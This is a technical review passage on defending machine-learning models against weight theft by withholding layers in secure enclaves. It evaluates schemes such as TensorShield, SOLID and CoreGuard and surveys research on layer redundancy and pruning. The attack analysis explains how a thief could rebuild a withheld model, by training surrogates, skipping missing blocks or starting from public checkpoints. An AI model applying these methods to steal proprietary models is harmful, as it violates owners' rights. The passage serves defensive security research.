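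Withholding more weights does not always protect a model better. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, they put four deep layers, containing over 85% of the model's weights, in the enclave, and the attack still worked. When they chose the weights using their own method, withholding about 8% was enough to bring the surrogate down to roughly the baseline.

Their method scores each tensor, meaning the block of weights that belongs to one layer or part of a layer. For a tensor k with n weights, the score is

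I_k = [(1/n) Σ_i (∂L/∂w_i) Δw_i] × [1 − cos(G_victim, G_public)]

The first bracket estimates how much the training updates Δw_i reduced the loss L, averaged over the tensor's weights so that large tensors don't score higher just because of their size. In the second bracket, G is a heat map of the parts of an image that matter to the decision at that layer, and cos measures how similar the victim model's map is to the public model's. If the two maps are the same, the score is zero, because the attacker can get an equivalent tensor from the public model and there is no point in withholding it.

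The owner then withholds the tensors with the highest scores and simulates the attack, withholding more tensors until the surrogate is at most one percentage point more accurate than the baseline. A full simulated attack would take 100 passes through the data. Sun and colleagues found that the first few passes predict the outcome, because surrogates that end up accurate start with a lower loss or improve at a different rate. Their procedure needed about 11 passes on average.

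For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, TensorShield selected tensors from shallow and deep layers. A standard importance measure, which does not compare the model with the public one, also selected five tensors that TensorShield left exposed. Three of these served the same function in the public model, and the other two scored highly mainly because they were large. Across all models and datasets, TensorShield withheld 70% fewer weights than this measure for the same protection.

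Zhang and colleagues found no systematic way to identify a safe setting, but they tried only simple rules, such as withholding the last layers or the largest weights. TensorShield shows that withholding far fewer weights can stop the same attack if the owner chooses them separately for each model. This fits the explanation that layers differ in how much private information they contain and how easily a public model can replace them.

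But the evidence that TensorShield is secure is partly circular. The owner keeps adding tensors to the protected set until a simulated attack fails, and Sun and colleagues then evaluated the result with the same kind of attack. On average, surrogates were 1.03 times as accurate as the baseline, which is close to what the selection procedure guarantees. An attacker with more queries, or one who trains on boundary activations, might still succeed by using the 92% of weights that are exposed.

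The time saved is also modest for small models. On a development board with a phone processor, ResNet18 took 0.30 seconds to classify a CIFAR-100 image with the whole model in the enclave and 0.12 seconds with TensorShield. For many apps, 0.30 seconds would be acceptable, so the owner could protect all of the model this way. The choice matters more for the larger images of Tiny ImageNet, where the time fell from 3.8 to 0.9 seconds with TensorShield.

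### Other evaluations

Later researchers have mostly confirmed that the earlier designs are weak. In *GroupCover*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a weakness common to designs that disguise weights, and report that it lets an attacker recover about 97% of the secret model. They propose a disguise with more randomness, which they say comes close to black-box protection and adds 19% to the running time. TensorShield's tests suggest that the slowdown is far greater on phones. On the same development board, GroupCover took 0.93 seconds for a CIFAR-100 image, three times as long as running the whole model in the enclave.

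In *MirageNet*, Zheng, Li and Ding (2026) gave the attacker up to 10% of the original training data, at least ten times as much as in the earlier benchmark. They used AlexNet, ResNet18, ResNet50 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

| Protection | Surrogate's accuracy as a multiple of baseline |
|---|---|
| None | 2.60 |
| Magnitude | 2.44 |
| SOTER | 2.25 |
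| ShadowNet | 1.95 |
| GroupCover | 1.14 |
| Their own design | 0.56 |

The multiples are lower than in the earlier benchmark, probably because more data makes the black-box attack stronger. The ranking also differs, with ShadowNet now well ahead of Magnitude. But the attacker still closed about 90% of the gap between the baseline and the unprotected model against Magnitude, and nearly 80% against SOTER, which is close to the original results.

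The 0.56 that Zheng and colleagues report for their own design can't be taken at face value. A multiple below 1 means the attacker would have built a more accurate surrogate by ignoring the exposed weights and starting from the public checkpoint. An attacker can always do that, so no design can really score below 1. Their preprint also still contains editing notes, including a reminder to fill in a percentage, so its other numbers warrant some caution.

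None of these evaluations is fully independent. Each appears in a paper that proposes a new defence, and a new defence looks better when the old ones fail. Ziqi Zhang, the first author of the original benchmark, is also an author of the GroupCover paper. The TensorShield and MirageNet papers share no authors with the benchmark, but they rely on similar attacks. This is partly because research on attacks focuses less on model theft than research on defences does. In the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, half of the defence papers deal with model theft, but only about a quarter of the attack papers do.

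Even so, researchers who design new protections now tend to treat the weakness of simple partitioning as established. *Amulet* (2025) lists unprotected layers and leaks from disguised weights as the two problems a new design has to solve. For larger models, owners often put every adapter (the small matrices added during fine-tuning) in the enclave, because only the adapters were trained on private data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *AegisGuard* that this slows the model too much, because activations constantly have to move in and out of the enclave, so they protect only the adapters that would help a thief most.

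## Which layers of a language model must be withheld, and how many?

Withholding one layer of an image classifier did little to prevent theft. But Huang and colleagues found that withholding one or two transformer blocks can protect a language model as well as withholding all of it, provided they are the first blocks and not the last. Their scheme for on-premises deployment, SOLID (Semi-Open Local Infrastructure Deployment), therefore locks only about 3% of a typical model. Another group, which gave its attacker different data and a different goal, found that withholding the first block provides almost no protection.

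### Three ways to attack a partly withheld language model

The attacker in Huang and colleagues' experiments sees both the victim model's answers and the withheld blocks' outputs. The attacker replaces the withheld blocks with randomly initialized blocks of the same design, then trains the resulting surrogate in one of three ways. FT-all updates every layer to match the victim model's answers. FT-closed uses the same answers but updates only the replacement blocks. SEM trains the replacement blocks by regression on the withheld blocks' outputs, without using the exposed layers.

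The attacker had 51,000 training examples, half from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and half from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers. The five victim models were the chat versions of Llama 2 70B and 7B, Mistral 7B, and two Microsoft models, Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) and Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion). Sixteen benchmarks tested reasoning, reading, factual knowledge, code, mathematics and general ability.

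The table shows the average distillation ratio after FT-all, in percent, for the four models in the main comparison.

| Victim model | Last block withheld | First blocks withheld | Everything withheld | Number of first blocks withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 77.9 | 21.9 | 22.8 | 2 of 80 |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.5 | 25.3 | 25.9 | 1 of 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.7 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 1 of 32 |
| Phi-2 | 88.9 | 23.9 | 22.4 | 2 of 32 |

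For Llama 2 70B, the withheld share is given as 1.25% in the paper's text but 2.5% in its results table. The table is probably right, since two of 80 blocks is 2.5%, and 1.25% is the share for the last block alone.

The choice of attack, including whether it froze the exposed layers, made almost no difference in these tests. With the last block of Llama 2 70B withheld, FT-all reached 77.9%, FT-closed 78.1% and SEM 77.4%. With the first two blocks withheld, all three reached about 22%.

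Withholding the last block protected some abilities. The surrogate of Mistral 7B kept 82% of the victim model's score on MMLU but only 40% on code and 31% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, whereas the surrogate of Phi-2 kept 91% on code and 86% on GSM8K. The surrogate of Llama 2 7B scored 10% higher than the victim model on MMLU, probably because half of the surrogate's training examples came from MMLU.

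More training data helped the attacker much more when the last block was withheld than when the first was. Huang and colleagues increased the training set for Llama 2 7B from 51,000 to 500,000 examples. With the last block withheld, the ratio rose from 86.5% to 96.9%, so the surrogate became nearly as good as the original. With the first block withheld, it rose from 25.3% to 25.8%.

### Position and number

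To find where the protection ends, Huang and colleagues repeated FT-all on Llama 2 7B, withholding a single block at a different position each time. The ratio stayed near 20% when the withheld block came before about the fourteenth of the 32 blocks, and was higher for later blocks. They call the point of change the transition layer. In Phi-2, where they withheld two neighbouring blocks at a time, only the first pair gave this level of protection. A rule such as "withhold something in the first third" would therefore have worked for Llama 2 7B but not for Phi-2.

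They also varied the amount withheld, starting with only the attention key matrix in the first block. In Llama 2 7B this matrix has 16.8 million weights, about 8% of the block. The surrogate kept about 85% of the victim model's performance when only this matrix was withheld, and 22% when the whole first block was. Withholding the entire model did not lower that figure further, so an owner defending against these attacks has no reason to withhold a second block.

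The owner has a reason not to withhold more layers than necessary, because customers can fine-tune only the exposed ones. Llama 2 7B's accuracy after fine-tuning on mathematics fell from 29% to 21% as the number of withheld blocks rose from one to five. The position of a single withheld block hardly affected fine-tuning. With SOLID, customers' results on six tasks stayed within 4% of those from fine-tuning a fully open model. On legal tasks, SOLID's gain over withholding nearly the whole model was 10% for Llama 2 70B, 35% for the 7B models and only 1% for Phi-2.

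### The transition-layer theorem

Huang and colleagues support the placement result with a theorem about a simplified transformer. A layer receives a matrix X, with one row for each token, and returns

φ_i(X) = X + A_i X, where A_i = softmax( X Q_i (X K_i)ᵀ / (√d_Q ‖X‖²) )

Q_i and K_i are the layer's weights, and d_Q is the number of columns in each. Every row of A_i contains positive numbers that add up to 1, so the layer adds a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors to each token's vector. This version leaves out the feed-forward part and further attention matrices found in real blocks.

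The model has L layers, and the attacker lacks only layer αL, so α = 0.25 means a layer a quarter of the way through. The theorem assumes that L goes to infinity, that no weight matrix has a norm above some limit D, that the possible inputs are countable, and that the replacement's weights come from a continuous random distribution. There is then a threshold α* between 0 and 1, which depends on D:

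- If α < α*, the surrogate's output, scaled to a fixed length, almost surely has rank one for every input.
- If α > α*, there is a victim model for which the output has a rank above one for some input, whatever weights the replacement has.

In the proof, rank one means that every token ends up with the same vector, so the surrogate can no longer distinguish the tokens.

The proof compares two growth rates. If all tokens have the same vector, a layer doubles it, because the average equals the vector itself. Differences between tokens grow by a factor of at most 1 + β per layer, where β is less than 1. If a bad replacement adds the same error to every token, that error doubles in each of the roughly (1 − α)L layers that follow, while the differences grow by at most (1 + β)^L over the whole network. The error wins if 2^(1−α) > 1 + β, which gives

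α* = log₂(2 / (1 + β))

With β = 0.5, the threshold is 0.42. With β = 0.9, it is 0.07.

Suppose two tokens have the values 1 and −1, and each gives a weight of 0.75 to itself and 0.25 to the other. One layer turns (1, −1) into (1.5, −1.5). If a faulty replacement adds 0.001 to both values and the attention weights stay the same, each later layer multiplies the ratio of the error to the difference between the tokens by 2/1.5. The error is only 0.3% of the difference after 4 layers, but about three times the difference after 28.

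The theorem doesn't show that SOLID is secure, though it gives a reasonable intuition for why early errors are worse. The two-token example and the second half of the proof both use inputs whose tokens add up to zero. In almost any real input, the tokens share a common part, which outgrows the differences between them even in the intact victim model. An infinitely deep victim model therefore also fails by the theorem's standard, so a rank-one output doesn't distinguish a bad surrogate from the original.

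The infinite depth also makes every replacement fail, however accurate it is. The theorem covers even weights that differ from the original ones by a tiny random amount, because even the smallest error eventually dominates. A model with 32 blocks may be too shallow for that to happen. If the error in the example were 0.000001, it would reach only 0.3% of the difference after 28 layers. Whether an attack succeeds thus depends on how accurate the replacement is, which the theorem does not take into account.

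### A score that needs no training

An owner could find the smallest safe set of blocks by running the full attack on the first block, then on the first two, and so on. To avoid this expense, Huang and colleagues propose a score called distillation difficulty:

DD(I) = E[loss(θ₀(I))]

Here I is the set of withheld layers, and θ₀(I) is the model with random weights in those layers and the original weights everywhere else. The owner measures this model's loss on 1,500 examples from MMLU and Alpaca, without any training. A high loss means the attacker starts from a model that performs very badly. For a small tolerance ε, SOLID withholds the first l blocks, where l is the smallest number for which DD is at least (1 − ε) times its value with all layers withheld.

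The justification is that training moves the weights of a very large model only slightly, so the loss after the attack should be close to the loss before it. In the experiments, the score predicted the attack's results well for four models. Its correlation with the average distillation ratio was −0.98 for Llama 2 7B and between −0.92 and −0.95 for Mistral 7B, Phi-2 and Phi-1.5. For OPT-350M, an older model with 350 million parameters, the correlation was only −0.33. In that model, the middle layers were the best to withhold, but SOLID can't select them because it always starts from the first block.

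A high correlation shows that the score predicts this attack. The score should work better the less an attack changes the weights, so it is least reliable against an attacker who trains for a long time. It also depends on the random start, so an attacker who begins with better weights has a lower initial loss and may face far less damage than the score implies. An owner could correct for this with little effort by calculating the score for every starting point an attacker might have, including a public checkpoint, and using the lowest result.

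### What a ratio of 22% means

As with PIQA, almost all of the 22% comes from guessing, because eight of the sixteen benchmarks offer a fixed choice of answers. On MMLU, Llama 2 7B had a ratio of 53.3% with everything withheld and 52.9% with only the first block withheld. Both are about what guessing among four options would give. On the code benchmarks, where guessing doesn't work, the ratio was 0.00% in both cases for all four models. On GSM8K it never exceeded 0.06%.

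The attacker recovered between 66% (Mistral 7B) and 86% (Phi-2) of the possible gain over a fully withheld model when the last block was withheld, but at most 2% when the first blocks were. The published ratios are measured from zero instead, which makes the difference between the two ends of the network look smaller.

The problem is the baseline, in which everything is withheld and the simulated attacker has to train a language model of up to 70 billion parameters from random weights on 51,000 examples. That is certain to fail, and no sensible attacker would try it. SOLID's surrogates did equally badly, so this attack failed completely, but a better attack might still be able to use the exposed 97% of the model.

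### CoreGuard's contrary result

*CoreGuard* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested an attacker who wants a model that is good at one task, rather than one that reproduces the victim model's answers, and who has the complete labelled training set for that task. The attacker copies the exposed weights into a surrogate with the same architecture and fine-tunes all of it on the true labels, without using the victim model's answers or boundary activations.

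The experiments covered Qwen2 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B, ChatGLM3 6B and Llama 3 8B. The four tasks were GSM8K, Spider (writing database queries), PubMedQA (medical questions) and SQuAD (reading comprehension). The table gives the surrogate's accuracy, first averaged over all 16 combinations of model and task, then for one of them.

| Withheld | Average accuracy | Llama 3 8B on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.8% | 53.1% |
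| First block | 45.9% | 47.8% |
| Last block | 47.5% | 51.3% |
| Random 20% of layers | 43.8% | 49.8% |
| Second half of the blocks | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Everything | 5.4% | 4.1% |

With the first block missing, the attacker still closed 87% of the gap between the fully withheld and the unprotected model. With the last block missing, they closed 91%. The first block was the better one to withhold in 12 of the 16 cases, but by an average of less than two percentage points. (The paper's own summary puts the last block slightly ahead, with surrogates 8.43 times as accurate as the baseline compared with 8.48 for the first block. Its individual results give 8.77 for the last block.)

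The GSM8K results are the hardest to reconcile with SOLID. When Huang and colleagues withheld the first block of Llama 2 7B, the surrogate solved essentially no problems. But when Li and colleagues withheld the first block of Llama 3 8B, the surrogate solved 48%, more than the 33% that Llama 3 itself solved before fine-tuning. The surrogate can't have learned this much mathematics from GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems alone, because an attacker with the same problems and none of the weights reached 4%. Most of the ability must have come from the exposed blocks, so the surrogate learned to use them without the original first block.

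Neither the range of tasks nor the choice of victim models convincingly explains why the two groups' results differ. Li and colleagues' attacker trained and tested on the same task, while a general-purpose surrogate has to handle every kind of text. But half of Huang and colleagues' training examples came from MMLU, and their surrogates still scored about as well as random guessing on it. The groups attacked different victim models, but each got consistent results on four of them.

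The gap seems more likely to come from a difference in how well the training worked. A random first block garbles the input to every block above it, and FT-all then trains those blocks on the garbled vectors, which may destroy what they had learned. Li and colleagues report the best of their runs, because a thief would use the best surrogate. Their description of the attack doesn't specify the missing block's starting weights, and better starting weights would also help to explain the gap. Either way, at least one attack can get past a missing first block, and a defence has to withstand the best attack available.

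Li and colleagues' results suggest that an owner must withhold far more blocks than SOLID does. Withholding a random 20% of the layers left the attacker with 83% of the possible gain, while withholding the second half of the blocks left only 2%. The amount needed to stop this attack therefore seems to be between a fifth and a half of the model. The comparison isn't exact, because the 20% was scattered through the network and the half was a single run of blocks.

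A test of CoreGuard supports the same conclusion. CoreGuard disguises all the blocks after a chosen point so that they no longer fit the earlier ones. When Li and colleagues moved that point, the attack worked best when the point was near either end of the network and worst when it was near the middle. They attribute this to the attacker having to retrain only one side. If the point comes after k of the L blocks, the attacker can retrain the shorter side, which has min(k, L − k) blocks. That number is highest when the point is in the middle. If the first block were as hard to replace as SOLID's results imply, a point just after it should have protected the model well.

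### What a better-funded attacker could change

Without spending more money, an attacker could start from something better than random weights. If the last matrix in a block's attention part and the last matrix in its feed-forward part are both zero, the residual connection passes the block's input on unchanged. Filling in the missing block this way gives the attacker a model that simply skips it. When Chen and colleagues removed blocks from Llama 2 7B to compress it, the model kept most of its multiple-choice accuracy even with nothing in their place. They removed the blocks the model could most easily do without, but skipping the tenth block alone probably wouldn't reduce the same model to guessing.

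Withholding any of the first 13 or so blocks seemed to protect Llama 2 7B equally well, but this flat part of the placement curve may therefore come largely from the random start. Only the very first blocks are likely to pass this test, since a model that skips them probably doesn't work. An owner who follows SOLID should withhold those blocks rather than an arbitrary block before the transition layer.

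An attacker who can see the withheld blocks' outputs should also be able to do better than SEM did. Two blocks of Llama 2 70B have about 1.7 billion weights. If the 51,000 examples averaged only 50 tokens, the recorded outputs would contain about 21 billion numbers. Many of these numbers repeat similar information, but a shortage of measurements hardly explains why the surrogate did no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues' replacement block also started from random weights but worked well after training on fewer texts. The first blocks may be much harder to imitate, or the surrogate's training may have been too short. To find out, an attacker could train the replacement on the boundary activations until the error stops falling, then train the whole surrogate briefly on the final answers.

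Data is easy to collect in SOLID's setting, because the customer runs the model on their own machines and nobody limits the number of queries. At 1,000 tokens per second, generating 51,000 examples of 200 tokens each would take less than three hours. Collecting 45 billion tokens, the most that NVIDIA used in *Puzzle*, would take nearly a year and a half at that rate, or about 52 days at 10,000 tokens per second. A company that wanted a copy of a valuable model could collect that much, though a single dishonest employee probably could not. The tenfold increase to 500,000 examples is a useful check, but it covers only a small part of this range.

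The experiments also did not test attackers who use public checkpoints. The Llama 2 chat models are fine-tuned from base models that Meta also released, so an attacker could take the missing blocks from the base models. SOLID is therefore a poor choice for an owner who has fine-tuned a public model, unless the fine-tuning changed the first blocks a lot. It makes more sense for a vendor who trained the whole model privately.

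Even against such a vendor, a thief would have an open model to start from. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tests defences against thieves who can only query a model and who train an open model on its answers. Jiang used Qwen3 14B as the victim and the open Qwen2.5 7B Instruct as the thief's starting model, and measured the results on mathematics, code and conversation. That starting model can do all three before the attack begins, whereas Huang and colleagues' fully withheld baseline scored zero on code and almost zero on mathematics.

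If the baseline is an open model, withholding every layer protects the victim model less than a ratio of 22% suggests. The exposed layers matter only if they help the attacker build something better than a well-trained open model. They don't matter if the victim model is no better than open models, but if it is far ahead, a surrogate could be worth building even if it recovers only part of the victim model's abilities.

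## Why are some transformer layers cheap to replace?

The residual connection lets an attacker who lacks a transformer block skip it. This takes no training, so withholding a block leaves the attacker, at worst, with the model as it would perform with that block deleted. How much deleting a block damages the model depends largely on how much the block changes its input.

### Small changes to a growing vector

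The final activations of a model with L blocks are the starting vector x_0 plus every block's contribution f_ℓ(x_ℓ), where x_ℓ is the block's input:

x_L = x_0 + f_0(x_0) + f_1(x_1) + … + f_{L−1}(x_{L−1})

Each block's input contains the contributions of earlier blocks, so deleting a block removes its own contribution and also disturbs every later block. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* that this disturbance should be small if the deleted block barely changed its input.

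Later blocks tend to make smaller relative changes. Most current language models rescale the input of each attention and feed-forward part to a standard size, so at the start of training every block's contribution is about equally large. The vector that carries the sum grows from block to block, so each contribution is smaller relative to it. Training could compensate by giving later blocks larger weights, but *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) points out that most training recipes penalise large weights.

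A common redundancy score is Block Influence, which Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *ShortGPT*:

BI_ℓ = 1 − average of (x_ℓ · x_{ℓ+1}) / (‖x_ℓ‖ ‖x_{ℓ+1}‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the block's input and output, and the average is over many tokens of text. A score of 0 means the block never changes the vector's direction.

Suppose an early block receives (4, 0) and adds (0, 3). Its output is (4, 3), so the cosine similarity between input and output is 4/5 = 0.8 and the score is 0.2. If a late block adds the same (0, 3) to (40, 0), the cosine similarity is 0.997 and the score is 0.003. Real middle blocks lie between these two cases. *FoldGPT* (2024) reports a cosine similarity above 0.9 for most of them, so their scores are below 0.1.

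A block with a low score can still be important, because the score treats all directions alike. In the example, deleting the late block changes the second number from 3 to 0. If a later layer uses only that number, it loses all the information it needs.

Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, used a more informative test of replacement. They trained models that differed only in depth, then replaced each block in turn with the linear map that best reproduced its outputs. They counted a block as effective if replacing it raised the loss by more than 10%. All 12 blocks in the shallowest model were effective, but only 18 of the 32 in the deepest were. (Their summary scores, 0.75 and 0.53, don't quite match these counts but also show a decline.) The threshold is high, however. In the deepest model, a 10% higher loss would raise perplexity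 from 13.5 to about 17.5, so some of the 14 "ineffective" blocks may still be useful.

### Models with a quarter or half of their layers removed

Researchers first removed layers to make models smaller and faster. Men and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring blocks from four models without retraining them. The table shows the models' scores before and after, in percent.

| Model | Weights removed | Average of 13 tests | MMLU | XSum |
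|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.1% | 47.8 → 41.2 | 45.4 → 44.0 | 19.4 → 0.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 24.6% | 55.1 → 50.5 | 55.0 → 54.7 | 23.5 → 17.6 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 24.2% | 57.7 → 49.1 | 53.9 → 45.8 | 20.8 → 0.04 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 24.7% | 62.3 → 54.4 | 59.5 → 52.1 | 25.0 → 15.1 |

The models kept 85–92% of their average score, but part of that comes from guessing, since most of the tests are multiple-choice. On XSum, where the model has to summarize a news article, both 7B models lost almost all of their score. Llama 2 7B's MMLU score does not reflect this drop.

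Gromov and colleagues removed runs of consecutive blocks, choosing the run whose input and output had the smallest angle between them. They then repaired the model by fine-tuning it on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, using a single GPU. As they removed more layers, accuracy on the MMLU benchmark stayed nearly flat at first and then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came after they had removed 45–55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in Qwen models.

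Other measures worsened as soon as any layers were removed. The loss on ordinary text rose steadily with each layer removed, and Llama 2 70B did worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge.

### What the later blocks do

Csordás and colleagues studied intact models, mainly Llama 3.1 70B working on GSM8K problems. They measured the size of each block's contribution relative to the vector it was added to. This ratio dropped sharply around the middle of the network and rose again only in the last few blocks.

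The researchers then skipped one block at a time. Skipping a block in the first half changed what many later blocks computed. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on later blocks and almost none on predictions for later tokens, but it affected the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping an early block did. The second-half blocks therefore contribute to the prediction, but they seem to adjust the next-token probabilities more or less independently instead of building on each other's results.

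This should help an attacker who lacks a late block, because errors in the replacement affect little besides the current prediction. Errors in the replacement for an early block reach most of the blocks after it. This fits the placement curve that Huang and colleagues measured for SOLID, where late blocks gave the least protection.

Csordás and colleagues found that the models didn't rely more on their later blocks for harder mathematics problems or for questions that combined more facts. They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen2.5 14B from those of the separately trained 1.5B version. The best predictions came from blocks at the same relative depth, which suggests that the larger model does similar work in smaller steps. If so, a small public model from the same family would give an attacker a rough guide to what the missing blocks compute.

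Most of these results come from only 10 or 20 examples per test. A larger follow-up, *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), also found that Qwen2.5 models underuse their depth across sizes, training methods and tasks, though some of its measures were unstable.

### The first blocks, the last blocks and a few exceptional weights

*Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) divided four models into groups of two neighbouring blocks and called a group critical if removing it alone more than doubled perplexity. It found 4 critical groups out of 14 in Qwen3 1.7B, 5 of 17 in Gemma 3 4B, 3 of 16 in Llama 3.1 8B and 3 of 20 in Qwen3 14B. The critical groups were usually the first ones in the model.

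The first blocks matter because the starting vector describes each token in isolation. They add information from neighbouring tokens, which greatly changes a vector that is still small, and every later block depends on the result. Other blocks can't easily replace them either. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) copied blocks of GPT-2 Medium into each other's places and measured the change in next-token probabilities as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence was below 0.10 for 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs but 2.60 for the first and second blocks. CheckFree's method of rebuilding a missing stage from its neighbours also failed for the first stage.

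The feed-forward part of the last block is especially important. When Men and colleagues deleted the last block of Llama 2 7B, perplexity rose from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only the feed-forward part raised it to 12.35, compared with 7.65 for deleting only the attention part. They think the feed-forward part helps the output layer choose the next token.

Some models also depend heavily on a handful of individual weights, sometimes called super weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed this for two OLMo models. But in Qwen2.5 1.5B and Gemma 2 9B, setting the largest weights to zero did no harm, so an owner can't find the critical weights by size alone. The critical weights seem to be the ones that produce unusually large activations.

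Mixture-of-experts models have similar weak points. Each block in these models contains many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing a few particular experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 made both models repeat themselves and lose the ability to reason. The set of these experts was largely the same for general text, mathematics and code.

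Removing most other experts does less damage. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed the most heavily used experts from one block of OLMoE at a time. In the early and middle blocks it tested, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average, or at most 9% higher perplexity. In the last block, removing two raised the loss by 0.155, and removing seven raised it by 0.431, or about 54% higher perplexity.

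The pattern varies between models. *Does a Global Perspective Help Prune Sparse MoEs Elegantly?* (2026) compared experts within each block of Mixtral-8x22B and DeepSeek-MoE and found that those in earlier blocks were generally less alike than those in later ones. However, OLMoE's early blocks show that a model can tolerate losing experts for reasons other than similarity.

Removing whole blocks may do more harm to mixture-of-experts models than to ordinary ones. Muhtar and colleagues found that using only some experts for each token slowed the growth of the vector passed between blocks, and that more of the blocks then contributed usefully. Results from removing layers of Llama 2 may therefore overstate how many layers a current mixture-of-experts model can lose.

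### The loss of reasoning

Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and small amounts of damage can ruin these chains. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed blocks from two such models, Qwen3 8B and s1.1 7B. They tested the cut-down models on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, and on other mathematics and science questions. With one of its 36 blocks missing, Qwen3 8B still mostly benefited from longer reasoning. With two or three missing, its accuracy collapsed and longer reasoning no longer helped. Losing just one block seriously damaged s1.1 7B. Qwen3 8B's MMLU score, by contrast, fell only gradually as the model lost more blocks.

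Many of the damaged models got stuck in loops. The intact Qwen3 8B repeated the same long passage at least ten times in 10% of its answers. That share rose to 40% after Wang and colleagues removed the block with the lowest Block Influence, and to 100% after they removed two. Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 worked solutions almost eliminated the literal repetition but didn't restore accuracy. The researchers leave open whether large-scale retraining would restore it.

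*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha et al., 2026) found that removing layers damages more than a model's written reasoning. It tested models on simple sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, where the first token is the whole answer. Removing a single block near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B caused substantial errors. Removing certain blocks from other models caused them to leave brackets unclosed in program code.

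After removing a quarter of the layers, the researchers fine-tuned the shortened models on answers from the originals. Llama 3.1 8B regained about 90% of its performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tests where it had to write an answer. To give the models the best chance on GSM8K, the researchers then updated all the weights and trained on the original models' solutions to GSM8K's own training problems. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5% (79.3% for the intact model), and Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 2.1% to 65.2% (89.4% intact). Mistral 7B reached only 11.3% (46.1% intact).

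How much reasoning ability a model loses depends on which weights are removed, as well as how many. In *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming*, Lim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of removing about 1.5 billion weights from Qwen3 14B, without retraining it. The table shows accuracy in percent on AIME 2025 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

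| Removed from Qwen3 14B | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.2 | 62.3 |
| Whole attention parts | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Whole feed-forward parts | 0.0 | 17.5 |
| The least important features within feed-forward parts | 62.2 | 55.4 |

Guessing would score 25% on GPQA, so the models in the middle two rows must often have failed to give a usable answer. In the last row, the model kept all its attention parts and a narrower version of its feed-forward parts. The features inside a feed-forward part differ greatly in importance. Lim and colleagues measured each feature's importance by multiplying its average squared activation by the squared size of its output weights, and the top 38% of features accounted for 89% of the total.

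The same happened with larger cuts. Lim and colleagues removed the equivalent of seven or nine of the 40 blocks from Qwen3 14B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Magistral Small. With three methods that remove or merge whole blocks, every model scored 0% on AIME at both sizes of cut. When they removed the same total amount by narrowing the feed-forward parts of low-scoring blocks, Qwen3 14B scored 64.4% on AIME 2025 with the seven-block cut and 56.7% with the nine-block cut.

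An attacker who wants the rebuilt model to reason well therefore can't skip a missing block, even if removing it barely lowers the MMLU score. But reasoning is probably easier to recover than it was in these experiments, which left the model shorter, so the remaining blocks had to compensate for the missing ones. An attacker can put a full-size block in the gap and train it, which none of these studies tried.

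### Deletion damage and recovery cost

If a model works almost as well without a block, the attacker already has a good surrogate, so withholding the block protects little. But even if deleting a block ruins the model, an attacker may be able to relearn it easily.

The output layer is the clearest example of a layer that is essential but easy to recover. A language model can't produce any text without it, yet an attacker who has the rest of the model and sees its full output scores can recover the layer by solving linear equations. A super weight is an even more extreme case because it is a single number, and an attacker who knows where it belongs could try different values until the loss falls. The Magnitude defence for image classifiers, which withholds only the largest weights, failed because removing those weights damages the model but doesn't make them hard to recover.

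The first transformer block may be another example. Deleting it ruins the model's performance, but it is still unclear how hard the block is to recover, because SOLID and CoreGuard report conflicting results.

Gromov and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which blocks to remove from Llama 2 70B. Their usual method chose blocks by similarity, while a simpler one removed the deepest blocks but kept the last. Before fine-tuning, the simpler method did far more damage, and accuracy quickly fell towards guessing. After the same short fine-tuning, the two methods gave almost the same results. Most of the extra damage had come from a mismatch where the remaining layers met, which a little training was enough to repair.

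Su and colleagues measured it more systematically. They built about 53,000 shortened versions of their four models by removing every combination of up to six two-block groups (up to four for Qwen3 14B). They tested each version with its gaps empty and with a linear map in each gap, fitted by least squares to the intact model's activations. Yun and colleagues used a similar repair in *Ghosted Layers*.

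The best blocks to remove were different when linear maps replaced them. With 12 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 blocks removed and not replaced, the best choice of blocks gave a perplexity of 84.2, compared with 13.7 for the intact model. Replacing those same blocks with linear maps lowered perplexity to 44.1, but replacing a different set lowered it to 35.1. Removing the run of consecutive blocks whose input and output were most similar gave a perplexity of 94.0, even with a map in their place.

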